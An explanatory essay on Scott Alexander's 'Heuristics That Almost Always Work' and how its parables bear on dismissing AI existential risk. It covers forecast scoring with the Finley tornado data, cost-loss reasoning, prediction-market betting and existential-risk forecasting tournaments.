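# Scott Alexander's "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" and the dismissal of AI risk

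## The essay, its parables and its claim

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, the successor to his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He published *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* there on 8 February 2022. The essay consists of seven short parables and about a page of argument. Most of the parables are about a person whose job is to catch a rare exception but who has stopped looking for it, because "nothing is happening" is almost always the right answer. Alexander thinks such a person adds nothing to what everybody already knew. He also thinks they do harm, because the public hears a confident expert and becomes surer than it has reason to be.

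The essay does not discuss artificial intelligence, but readers have applied it to AI because a common reason for not worrying about AI has the same form as the rules in the parables: people have predicted technological disaster many times, and it has not happened.

### Some terms

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that someone applies instead of examining the case at hand, such as "a noise in the night is only the wind". A heuristic's accuracy depends on the base rate, which is how often the event happens across all cases. If burglars cause one noise in a thousand, the base rate is 0.1%. A false alarm is a warning about a disaster that doesn't happen, such as an evacuation ahead of a hurricane that turns out to sea. A missed event is a disaster that comes without warning, such as cancer in a patient whom a doctor sent home with aspirin.

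Estimating a base rate requires a reference class, the set of past cases to which one compares the new one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with car insurance. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and can narrow the class by age or type of car. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and they are harder to estimate this way. There are no past cases, for example, of an engineered plague that killed everyone. The same article concludes that existential risk from AI has no reference class. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* instead puts the base rate of human extinction at zero and argues that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there. But a base rate of zero already assumes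 a reference class, perhaps all the years humanity has survived or all technologies, so the two positions also disagree about whether AI risk has one.

Track-record dismissal is the argument that people can set AI risk aside because earlier fears or predictions of disaster proved wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) opens by listing predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming would bring down civilisation, and ends the list with the fear of AI. The argument can also sway people who know the case for AI risk well. A contributor to *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* ("x-risk" means existential risk) counted the poor record of technology doomsayers among six considerations that still made them distinctly more sceptical.

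### The guard, the futurist and the queen

The guard works at the Pillow Mart in Topeka, Ohio. Thieves rob a building like his once every decade or two, so he may well retire without having met one. At first he gets up whenever he hears a noise, but it is always the wind. After a while he stops getting up, and this policy is right 99.9% of the time. (That percentage fits the robbery rate if he hears one or two suspicious noises a week.) Alexander concludes that the guard has ruled out in advance the only situation in which he could be useful, and that a rock with the words "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" on it could do his job equally well. Every later parable includes the rock, with a different inscription each time, to represent an expert who always gives the same answer.

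The guard is a poor example if taken literally. In *Rock is Strong*, a parable-by-parable reply, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that most of a pillow shop guard's value comes from being visible to would-be robbers, employees and the insurance company, none of whom would mistake a rock for a guard. One reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten argued that a rock in the guard's chair would attract robbers and so change the odds that made the rock accurate. Alexander's "no value" therefore applies only to telling robbers from wind, which is the part of the job he cares about.

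The futurist comments on press releases from technology companies and denies whatever they promise. He says cars will stay on the ground and people will keep paying with dollars and Visa cards. He also denies that politics will bring either a slide into dictatorship or a new age of citizen government. His rivals sometimes fall for a scam or a fashion and he never does, so in Alexander's telling he has the best forecasting scores, though whether he really would depends on how one scores forecasts. His rock reads "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING".

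The rule "nothing ever changes" is harder to apply than the guard's, because it is much less clear what counts as an exception. Someone has to decide which changes it covers and over how many years, and its success rate depends on those decisions. Zvi notes that plenty of countries have collapsed into dictatorship, some recently, and that a man who bet against every strange new vehicle would have lost heavily when cars and aeroplanes arrived.

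Readers of Astral Codex Ten proposed the economist Bryan Caplan as a real-life counterpart to the characters in the parables. He has a perfect record in public bets, largely from expecting the status quo to hold. Another reader replied that the odds matter, and that Caplan seems to be good at finding people who will bet on upheaval at close to even money. One of his bets is that the world will not end before 1 January 2030. He has already paid out $100 and will collect $200, adjusted for inflation, if he is right. A loss on this bet could never appear in his record, because nobody would be alive to count it.

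The queen rules a volcanic island. Her wisest men have worked out that the volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any given year, whatever it did the year before. The signs of an eruption are faint, such as a slight change in the colour of the lava or the smell of the sulphur. She founds a learned society to watch for them, but does not know that two sorts of people join. Honest vulcanologists try to read the signs as well as they can, while members of the Cult of the Rock secretly consult a stone inscribed "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING".

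Occasionally an honest vulcanologist thinks the lava looks odd and tells the queen, who panics and asks everyone else. The other honest ones say that it is a hard question, that the lava is always odd in some way, and that this could be the exception. The cultists check their rock and tell her not to worry. When the volcano does not erupt, the queen punishes the man who raised the alarm, grumbles at the colleagues who would not commit themselves, and promotes the cultists. Her successors do the same for five hundred years, until every adviser at court belongs to the cult. Then the lava looks a bit strange and the sulphur smells different. The reigning queen asks the cultists whether they are sure, and they say they are. When the earth starts to shake, she asks again. They examine the rock with magnifying glasses and find the same words on it, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

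If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of five hundred quiet years in a row is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The cult was therefore more likely than not to go five centuries without an error while knowing nothing about volcanoes. The queens took that record as a sign of skill. By then they had also driven out everyone who might have predicted an eruption from the lava, a kind of harm the lazy guard never does to his employer.

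Alexander tells the remaining four more briefly or with less at stake for the argument:

- The doctor tells every patient that it is nothing and to take two aspirin, and over a career she probably misses two or three cases of cancer or something equally terrible.
- The sceptic used to research strange claims before debunking them and now simply insults whatever sounds weird, which served her well on hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin as Covid treatments and badly on fluvoxamine.
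- The interviewer hires whoever has the best college and the longest experience, and gets very good employees by a method that would fit on a rock.
- The weatherman of a port town always denies that a hurricane is coming, and when one does come and kills many people, the businessmen, journalists and politicians who liked his forecasts have him back.

### The argument

The reasoning that Alexander draws out of the stories has five steps.

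1. The rule is usually right. Most inventions do not change everything, most new diseases do not become pandemics, and most dark-horse candidates lose.
2. Some of the exceptions matter so much that people pay experts to spot them.
3. The rule is very hard to beat, so the experts feel a temptation to copy it in private while claiming in public to use something subtler.
4. Whoever pays such experts is wasting the money.
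5. The public becomes more certain than it should be. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen, and then hears several experts agree on what sounds like further evidence, may move to 99.999%. The experts had only the rule that everyone had already, so the right figure was still 99.9%.

Alexander regards the fifth step as a separate harm from the wasted money, and it is the more interesting of the two. The seemingly small move from 99.9% to 99.999% confidence cuts the estimated risk of disaster a hundredfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, even though nobody has looked at the volcano.

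Alexander does not say that the rule is bad. He writes that people who are often drawn to contrarian ideas should cherish the sceptic's rock, which is inscribed with the claim that the listener's contrarian idea is wrong. He objects to the person who stands next to the rock and charges for reading it aloud. On its own, the argument therefore gives people who have let expert agreement pull their estimate of a disaster below the base rate a reason to raise it back to that rate, but no higher.

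The argument depends mostly on its third step, an empirical claim about how experts behave. Alexander suggests some causes: laziness, the special embarrassment of failing where a rock would have succeeded, and the tendency for people who never raise false alarms to look more accurate and get ahead. But the essay offers almost no evidence that real experts behave this way, let alone how many do. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten found the essay unconvincing because it draws a sweeping conclusion from made-up examples. Another defended the stories by comparing them to exercises in a mathematics textbook, which are simple so that the reader can see what they have in common. That is a fair defence of the parables as explanation, but they still aren't evidence about real experts.

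Other readers supplied real cases. One wrote that the risk models for mortgage-backed securities in 2007 all contained a rock with the words "REAL ESTATE PRICES NEVER FALL". A reply noted that prices had already fallen in Japan and Britain within living memory, and that nobody had a principled reason to think America was different. Another reader described a mother who had felt exhausted for months. Her doctor told her to lose weight and did not examine her swollen belly. Her dentist examined it and sent her straight to the emergency room, where she was found to have lymphoma and a nine-inch tumour. She survived. These cases show that the behaviour exists in finance and medicine, but the essay leaves open how common it is, and whether it is common in any particular field that issues reassurance.

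### Black swans

Many readers thought they had seen the idea before in the work of Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan" for a rare event with enormous consequences that past experience gave people no reason to expect. In a note added to the essay, Alexander agreed that black swans make great examples but said he meant something slightly different. His heuristics include "hire the person from the top college" and "believe experts", and a school dropout outperforming a top graduate is surprising but hardly a typical black swan. He was arguing that when experts rely on a heuristic, everyone else predictably becomes too confident in it, not just that rare events sometimes happen.

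The distinction fits the parables fairly well. The islanders know the volcano can erupt and even know the odds, so it is not strictly a black swan. They lose the ability to act on that knowledge through the people they employ to keep watch. Zvi accepts that black swans account for only some of what goes wrong in the stories, and adds that people can give a rare catastrophe too much weight as well as too little. He thinks the problem often starts with incentives. An adviser who gets into trouble for every warning will stop giving them, whether or not the heuristic is accurate.

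### How close the essay comes to AI

The essay comes closest to AI risk near the end, where Alexander lists seven statements of the kind a rock could make. The last is "This potential threat won't destroy the world." He names no particular threat. He says all seven statements are almost always true, but that they tempt people to be more certain than they should be. People sometimes attribute to this essay the idea that fears about technology are moral panics. That idea appears later in his writing on AI, in a 2024 Astral Codex Ten piece about the "coffeepocalypse" argument, which compares past fears about coffee with present fears about AI.

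Readers made the connection to AI risk. Zvi mostly defends the weatherman, because vague hurricane warnings can cost a port more than they save, but he writes that the calculation looks very different if the "hurricane" is a plague that kills everyone or an unsafe artificial general intelligence (a system with broadly human-level abilities or better). A commenter on Astral Codex Ten used the AI example to argue against the essay. The commenter argued that robberies happen all the time and guards keep them rare, whereas a takeover by an artificial general intelligence has never happened, so no record yields a probability for it and the only sensible course is to analyze that one case in detail. This is a real limit on the parables, because the queen's wise men could give her a figure of 1 in 1,000 and nobody has an equivalent for AI.

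Readers apply the essay to AI risk anyway because the track-record argument for dismissing that risk is a heuristic that could easily be written on a rock. "The predicted catastrophe will not happen" has been right about human extinction every time so far, can be repeated without any knowledge of AI, and would have been just as right up to now even if the danger were real.

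## How a rule can be right 99.9% of the time and tell you nothing

In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. For each district he said whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, and in July he published results showing that over 95% of his forecasts had come true. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that Finley would have scored higher if he had never forecast a tornado.

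Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the three months of forecasts:

| | Tornado came | No tornado came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, which is 96.6%. Someone who always answered "no tornado" without looking at a weather map would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

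Yet Finley clearly knew something about tornadoes. When he forecast one, it came 28% of the time, and when he didn't, one came less than 1% of the time. Percentage correct hides this because it treats all errors as equally bad. If Finley had dropped his 100 warnings, he would have got rid of 72 false alarms and missed 28 more tornadoes, and his score would have gone up. (Some of the 72 may not even have been false alarms. Finley himself said that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the territory.)

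### The likelihood ratio

A better measure of what a forecast tells you is its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of hearing the forecast if the event is coming, divided by the probability of hearing it if the event is not coming. Multiplying the odds you started with by this ratio gives the odds you should hold afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(forecast | event) / P(forecast | no event)

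Finley forecast a tornado 54.9% of the time when one occurred and 2.6% of the time when none did, so his warnings had a likelihood ratio of about 21. A warning raised the odds of a tornado in a given district from about 1:54 to about 1:2.6, which is the 28% probability in the table.

Someone who always answers "no tornado" gives that answer with probability 1 whether or not a tornado is coming. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the answer leaves the odds of a tornado unchanged. This is true whether the constant answer is right 60% of the time or 99.9% of the time. Its accuracy reflects only how rare tornadoes are, which the listener could have looked up. In 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a score that accounts for this. He subtracted Finley's false-alarm rate, 2.6%, from his hit rate, 54.9%, which gives Finley 0.52 and any constant answer exactly zero.

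A forecaster can also have a ratio of 1 while often changing the forecast. Zvi imagines a shaman who throws bones every month and warns of a hurricane when they land the wrong way. Murphy describes a real case that comes close. The meteorologist Köppen compared two sets of temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. The weather turned out cold 50% of the time when the month-ahead forecast was "warm" and 54% of the time when it was "cold". With the daily forecasts, it turned out cold 8% of the time after "warm" and 95% of the time after "cold".

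A person who doesn't know the base rate can still learn something from the rock. Zvi's example is a new guard who thinks that any noise has a 50% chance of being a robber. Reading "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" would bring him much closer to the truth. But he would be learning about noises at the Pillow Mart in general, and he only has to learn that once. Alexander's argument is about people who already know the base rate, and they learn nothing new from the rock.

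Zvi also objects that the guard and the doctor aren't really rocks. The guard would get up if he heard things being smashed, and the doctor would have someone examine a giant growth on a patient's nose. This is true, so both have a likelihood ratio above 1 for blatant cases. But they still ignore faint signs, as a rock would, and detecting those is the reason for employing someone with training.

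### One eruption in a thousand years

Suppose the queen's volcano erupts once in 1,000 years, and odd lava or a strange smell appears in ten of those years, including the year of the eruption. An expert who warns the queen in all ten years is right in 991 years out of 1,000, or 99.1%. The rock, which never predicts an eruption, is right in 999, or 99.9%. But the expert warned the queen before the only eruption and in just 9 of the 999 quiet years, so the expert's warning has a likelihood ratio of 111. It raises the chance of an eruption that year from 0.1% to 10%.

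The rock's accuracy also depends on how often someone consults it. If the queen asked every day instead of every year, the rock would be right 99.9997% of the time about the same volcano. A former lifeguard made a similar point in a comment on Zvi's post. Lifeguards look over the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, and the commenter estimated that someone was drowning in about one look in 100,000. A rock could therefore be right 99.999% of the time at that pool, but the lifeguard thought that record would have meant at least one dead child.

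So far the expert has only been able to say yes or no. If she can state probabilities, she will say 10% in the ten years with signs and 0% in the rest. There are two common ways to score forecasts like these. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The logarithmic score adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

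logarithmic score = −Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is better for both. The expert's squared errors are 0.01 in each of the nine false alarms and 0.81 in the year of the eruption, for a total of 0.90, or 0.0009 per year. The rock has one error of 1, or 0.0010 per year. For comparison, another forecaster always gives the base rate of 0.1%, and one more always says 0.001%, the overconfident figure that Alexander fears the public will reach after listening to the experts.

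| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score, total |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (10% in the ten years with signs, otherwise 0%) | 0.0009 | 3.25 |
| Always 0.1% | 0.0010 | 7.91 |
| Always 0.001% | 0.0010 | 11.52 |
| Rock (always 0%) | 0.0010 | infinite |

The Brier scores are nearly level, and to four decimal places nobody could use them to tell a person who knows the base rate from one who is a hundred times too confident. The logarithmic scores separate all four. The rock's score is infinite because it gave no chance at all to something that happened. (The expert takes the same risk in the 990 years when she says 0%. If the volcano could erupt without any signs, she would be wise to say something slightly higher.)

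These numbers help with a disagreement about the futurist, who denies that anything will ever change. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the futurist beats everyone on both Brier scores and "Bayes points", which most naturally means a logarithmic score. Zvi replies that he would not. If the futurist gives almost no chance to every upheaval, the first one that happens makes his Brier score much worse, and he loses all his Bayes points.

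Zvi is right about the logarithmic score but overstates the damage to the Brier score, because a single miss can add at most 1 to the sum. Over 1,000 forecasts, that raises the average by at most 0.001. The rock even beats some people who are paying attention. An expert who declared a 100% chance of eruption in all ten years would have a Brier score of 0.009, nine times worse than the rock's. So Alexander's futurist could well win on Brier scores if his rivals predict upheavals too confidently. He would lose to a rival who gives sensible probabilities, and by more than the rock does, because upheavals are more common than eruptions. If one in twenty of the changes he denies comes about, his Brier score is 0.05, and a rival who can tell the likely changes from the unlikely ones could score much better.

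But neither score reveals the rock's flaw until the volcano erupts. Before then, the rock has a perfect zero on both, while the expert has a small penalty for each false alarm.

### When a warning is worth its cost

All of this leaves out how much the errors cost. Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss of L that would otherwise happen with probability p. Going without the precaution costs pL on average, so the precaution is worth taking when p is greater than C/L. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which a forecast user should take whenever the probability of the loss is above 10%.

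Suppose evacuating the island for a year does 1 unit of harm and an eruption with everyone at home does 50. The queen should then evacuate whenever the chance of an eruption is above 1/50, or 2%. The expert's warnings carry a 10% chance, so she should heed them. Over the 1,000 years, that means ten evacuations and 10 units of harm, while listening to the rock means one eruption with everyone at home and 50 units. Following the expert therefore reduces the total harm by 40 units, even though the expert is less accurate than the rock.

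If the loss from an eruption is only 5, the threshold rises to 20% and the queen should ignore the warnings, because heeding them still means a total loss of 10, while ignoring them means a loss of 5. The expert knows as much about the volcano as before, but the queen would do just as well with the rock. If the loss from an eruption is above 1,000, a queen with no expert should evacuate every year, even though "the volcano is not erupting" is still right 99.9% of the time. An expert would then reduce her total loss by 990 by telling her which ten years to evacuate.

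People understood this soon after Finley. Murphy quotes an 1890 paper in which Nichols argued that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary weather forecast. By this reasoning, Finley's 28% was high enough to justify any precaution that cost less than 28% of the losses it would prevent. However, 28% was the chance of a tornado somewhere in a large district, and the chance for any one farm was much smaller.

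Zvi's defence of the weatherman is about C and L. He supposes that the port has a hurricane about once in twenty years and that the other forecasters' warnings are so vague that each one means only a 2% chance of a hurricane. Cancelling voyages over a 2% chance might well cost more than the ships are worth. He accepts that at 20% the weatherman should probably lose his job. We can't tell from the parable which figure is right. Zvi thinks the hurricane can't have been that bad, since the businessmen, journalists and politicians all forgave the weatherman, but their forgiveness is weak evidence because it leaves out the people who drowned.

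He goes further and says that some warnings have negative value. A warning can't leave someone worse off if they are free to ignore it. In the example where the loss from an eruption is 5, the expert's warnings are worth nothing to a queen who can ignore them, and they do harm only if she has to act on each one. Zvi thinks people are often in that position. His examples include a patient whose family and doctors will push for a miserable and useless cancer treatment, and a positive Covid test in a healthy four-year-old that forces many other people into quarantine.

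He defends the doctor with similar arithmetic. At two patients an hour for forty years, she sees 160,000 people. If she misses three cancers, and treatment would have saved two of those patients, testing everyone would take 80,000 tests per life saved. At $100 a test, each life saved would cost $8 million, not counting harm from false positives and unnecessary treatment.

Zvi's figures make a good case against testing everyone, but a much weaker one against examining patients to decide whom to test. The doctor in the parable used to examine her patients and then stopped. If a short examination could pick out the one patient in a hundred who needs a test, without missing the two who could be saved, the cost of tests per life saved would fall from $8 million to $80,000. The expert on the island does the same thing when she narrows 1,000 years down to ten.

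Zvi adds that the doctor, like the guard, has value beyond detection because she reassures people. But he points out that her reassurance stops working once everyone knows she tells every patient to take two aspirin. It works only while her patients believe she would have said something different if they had been ill, which means believing that her likelihood ratio is well above 1.

The formula also shows why Zvi makes an exception for threats that kill everyone. As L grows, the threshold C/L falls towards zero, and even a small probability can justify an expensive precaution. The rule also becomes less reliable, because it minimizes average cost over many repeated decisions, and nobody can repeat a decision that ended in extinction. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* lecture notes warn of a milder version, in which a small chance of catastrophe falls below a client's threshold,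 so the client takes no precaution and may be financially ruined. An enormous L also causes the opposite problem. Almost any precaution passes the test at almost any probability, so the decision depends on how good the estimate of p is and what the precaution would really cost, neither of which we can learn from the rock.

### Betting that nothing ever happens

In April 2026 Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, released a program called Nothing Ever Happens that puts the futurist's rule into practice. It trades on Polymarket, a website where people buy Yes or No contracts on future events. The program buys only No contracts, which pay $1 if the event doesn't happen. According to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*, the idea came from the statistic that 73.3% of all Polymarket questions resolve to No.

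Protos reported that the program was losing money but gave no figure, and Crispin had told people not to expect a profit. The arithmetic is better evidence than the program's record. If No contracts cost 75 cents and pay out 73.3% of the time, the buyer loses an average of 1.7 cents per contract despite usually being right. Other traders also know that most things don't happen, so the price already reflects it.

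Crispin tried to get around this by setting a maximum price of 65 cents. That would make a profit of more than 8 cents per contract on average if questions where No is that cheap also resolved to No 73% of the time. There is no reason to expect that, because No is usually cheap when traders have reason to think the event will happen. The program therefore picks the questions where the 73% rate is least likely to hold.

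The 73% partly comes from how Polymarket divides up its questions. The site had a separate market for each candidate in the 2024 presidential election, for example, so one election produced one Yes and many Nos. Bundling questions has the reverse effect. Polymarket also sells contracts on whether any of several unlikely things will happen, such as China invading Taiwan or bitcoin reaching $1 million. In the 2026 edition, traders gave only a 56% chance that none of them would happen. Ten independent events with a 5.6% chance each would give about the same figure, so someone could deny each of the ten with 94% confidence and still have only slightly better than even odds of being right about all of them.

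The rule can make money where prices are wrong. Studies of betting have long found a favourite–longshot bias, in which people pay too much for unlikely outcomes and slightly too little for likely ones. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found this bias in over 300,000 prices from Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange for similar contracts. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The profit is small because a few cents of mispricing is a small share of a high price. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% on average, but a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gains only about 3%. The bias showed signs of having weakened by 2025.

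The evidence from Polymarket is shakier. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades and found that long shots, bought below 10 cents, lost 19% of the money spent, though the margin of error included no loss. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.8%. When they grouped related contracts by event and weighted every event equally, the long shots earned 4%.

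Betting on No seems to do best when the question is about a particular person or company, such as whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders overpaid for Yes on such questions at every price level, not only for long shots. Edelstein (2026), in *Study's Finding*, reports some of their figures. Contracts priced to imply around a 46% chance of Yes resolved Yes only 21% of the time. The profits, which averaged 1.91 cents per contract, went to traders who posted offers and waited for others to accept them.

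No also won most questions about the wider economy, such as inflation or the stock market (61%, compared with 67.5% of questions about a single person or company). But the prices on the economic questions were much closer to correct, and the same kind of trader made only 0.82 cents. How often No wins is therefore a poor guide to whether betting on it is profitable. The profit depends on how far the people on the other side have overestimated the chance of Yes, like the new guard who thinks every second noise is a robber.

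## How experts come to repeat the rule, and why their agreement misleads

The Cult of the Rock can take over the queen's learned society without anybody planning it. Suppose an honest vulcanologist has a 1% chance each year of raising a false alarm and being dismissed by the queen. Honest vulcanologists who retire are replaced by their honest pupils, but those who are dismissed are replaced by cultists. After 100 years, honest people hold 0.99^100 of the posts, or 37%, and after 500 years they hold less than 1%. The chance of an eruption within those 500 years is only 39%. For any one post, the odds are about ten to one that a false alarm comes before an eruption.

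This would happen even if nobody on the island were lazy or dishonest. Some vulcanologists are slower to worry than others, and a queen who dismisses people for false alarms will end up with those who are slow to worry. They may all sincerely believe they are basing their judgments on the lava.

Alexander also blames laziness and shame. Laziness leads the guard and the doctor to stop checking, but shame can affect experts who still check. An expert who sees signs of a 10% chance of an eruption knows that if she warns the queen, she will probably look foolish by the end of the year, and that a rock would have done better. If she keeps quiet and the volcano erupts, her colleagues will have missed it too. So she may keep quiet even though the queen would gladly evacuate over a 2% chance.

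### What the queen rewards

Zvi blames the queen, who said she wanted to know when the volcano might erupt but rewarded people for telling her it wouldn't and never looked at their reasons. He compares her to someone who penalises a machine-learning system for approving bad drugs and then finds that it approves none. In his version, the inscription on the rock is "TELL THE QUEEN THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING."

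Zvi imagines a faction that agrees to stop reporting 1% chances but still means to report anything above 10% or 25%. Its members spend their time studying the volcano while their rivals throw parties and take control of hiring, and the faction eventually disappears. He thinks this happens in every organisation in the long run unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to stop it. One of his readers disagreed, saying institutions in the recent past often behaved quite a bit better, but neither offers data.

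Alexander makes a similar point about the bankers of 2008. People said the bankers had a rock inscribed "HOUSING PRICES ALWAYS GO UP", but he thinks the inscription was really about getting a bailout if prices fell. Such a banker may know that prices can fall, but his reassurance is worthless to a listener because he would give it either way.

Zvi suggests several remedies, some of which would work much better than others. The queen could work out how often honest experts ought to raise an alarm and become suspicious when they go too long without one. This is slow if alarms are rare. A society that should warn her about once a century will stay silent for a century 37% of the time by chance, and she would have to wait 300 years before the chance of continued silence fell to 5%. She could speed this up by also asking for reports of weaker signs. If those normally appear once a decade, 30 years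 without a report would be about as suspicious as 300 years without an alarm.

She could also set up three departments that don't talk to each other, and punish any department that stays silent when the other two warn her. That works only while at least two are honest. Once two of them consult the rock, they never warn her, and the honest department is alone whenever it does.

Zvi's best idea is a drill in which the queen occasionally has someone dump strange-smelling stuff beside the volcano and waits to see who reports it. A cultist fails the first drill, so she can find out who is looking without waiting for an eruption. The drill doesn't test whether the people who pass can tell dangerous lava from lava that is merely odd. To learn that, she would have to follow another of Zvi's recommendations and have someone judge whether the evidence justified each warning, whether or not the volcano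 then erupted.

### What a second opinion is worth

Alexander also worries about a listener whose confidence rises from 99.9% to 99.999% because several experts agree. That raises the odds from 999:1 to 99,999:1, which is justified only if the experts' reassurances have a combined likelihood ratio of about 100. Two reassurances would be enough if they were independent and each had a ratio of 10, because the likelihood ratios of independent evidence multiply.

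A ratio of 10 is a lot to expect. An expert who says "no eruption" in 99% of quiet years would have to catch nine out of ten eruptions to reach it. If she catches only half, her ratio is about 2, and the listener would need seven independent experts like her. In practice they would not be independent, because they all look at the same lava and would tend to miss the same eruptions. Experts who just repeat the rule have a ratio of 1 each, so the combined ratio of a hundred of them is also 1.

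A listener who can't tell which kind of expert she has can still put a limit on how much their agreement should reassure her. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the whole profession consults the rock. If an eruption were coming, she would have at least a 50% chance of hearing unanimous reassurance anyway. Unanimous reassurance is therefore at most twice as likely when no eruption is coming as when one is, however many experts join in, so her estimate of the risk should fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000 at the lowest.

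Alexander calls this a false consensus produced by an "information cascade", a term from economics. Abhijit Banerjee described the idea in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Each of 100 people starts out slightly favouring A. Then 99 of them get private information that B is better, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person sees that choice, which cancels out her own information, so she follows her initial preference and also goes to A. Everyone after her does the same, and B stays empty.

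In the same year, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a similar model to explain fads. In their basic model, if each person's private information is right 70% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about a quarter of the time, however many people join.

Alexander uses the term more loosely. The diners' private information gets lost because they sensibly learn from each other, whereas the cultists have none to lose and copy a rock that everyone else could have read, not each other. In the models, people also understand what is going on. Someone who arrives late at restaurant A knows that the long queue rests on one or two people's information, so a single good review of B could send her there. The listener in Alexander's essay, however, mistakenly counts the same evidence several times. His story has a true cascade only where an honest vulcanologist notices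 odd lava, sees that nobody else is worried, and concludes that she must have misread it.

Zvi replies that this overconfidence is mostly the listener's fault. Anyone who knows that a rule is right 99.9% of the time should expect experts to agree with it, and should hardly change their mind when they hear the experts agree. He adds that unprompted reassurance from an expert would probably make him slightly less sure, because the expert must have had some reason to bring it up.

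He is more worried about a rule that is right 90% of the time, where the experts' agreement could raise a listener's confidence well above 90%. But he thinks some of that increase is justified, because the experts are confirming that the listener has picked the right reference class. Suppose a listener sees an 80% chance that a threat belongs to a class where 5% of cases end badly, and a 20% chance that it belongs to one where 30% do. Her overall estimate is 10%. If experts who know the difference tell her it is the first kind, her estimate should fall to 5%, even if none of them has examined the case any further. She should make this adjustment only once, and only if the experts would have spoken up had it been the second kind.

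### Do low forecasts of AI risk come from a rock?

Forecasting tournaments are a bit like the queen's drills, because they include questions that somebody can check within a few years, but they are poorly suited to predicting extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around these problems with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

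The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the same write-up has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the two figures are probably swapped.) Over four stages, the participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and wrote down their reasons.

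The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for questions beyond 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds during the tournament, although they could earn money by persuading others.

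The superforecasters' 0.38% is low, but they don't seem to have treated every danger alike, as they would have if they were following the sign on Alexander's rock. They rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons and almost 90 times as likely as extinction from natural causes. Their estimates also changed with the question. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and to 3% with the deadline moved to 2200.

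Zvi imagines that the best superforecaster keeps the futurist's rock on the desk as a reminder not to get carried away by strange ideas. That seems a fair description of these forecasts. The superforecasters may well have started from the rule that the world rarely ends, but they adjusted it for the case at hand. It is much harder to say whether they adjusted it enough.

Their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they did. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, which may be why they predicted superforecasters' answers better than the experts did. In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower risks, and the top fifth of superforecasters by this score had a median of 0.088%. This pattern can't be dismissed, because some evidence suggests that good reciprocal scorers are also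 more accurate on short-term questions. But every adviser in the last years of the queen's court would have had a perfect reciprocal score, because they all knew exactly what the others would say.

The experts' agreement has similar problems. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted a figure from its report: about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

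*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes the participants who were most worried about AI. They made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely where nobody could prove them wrong.

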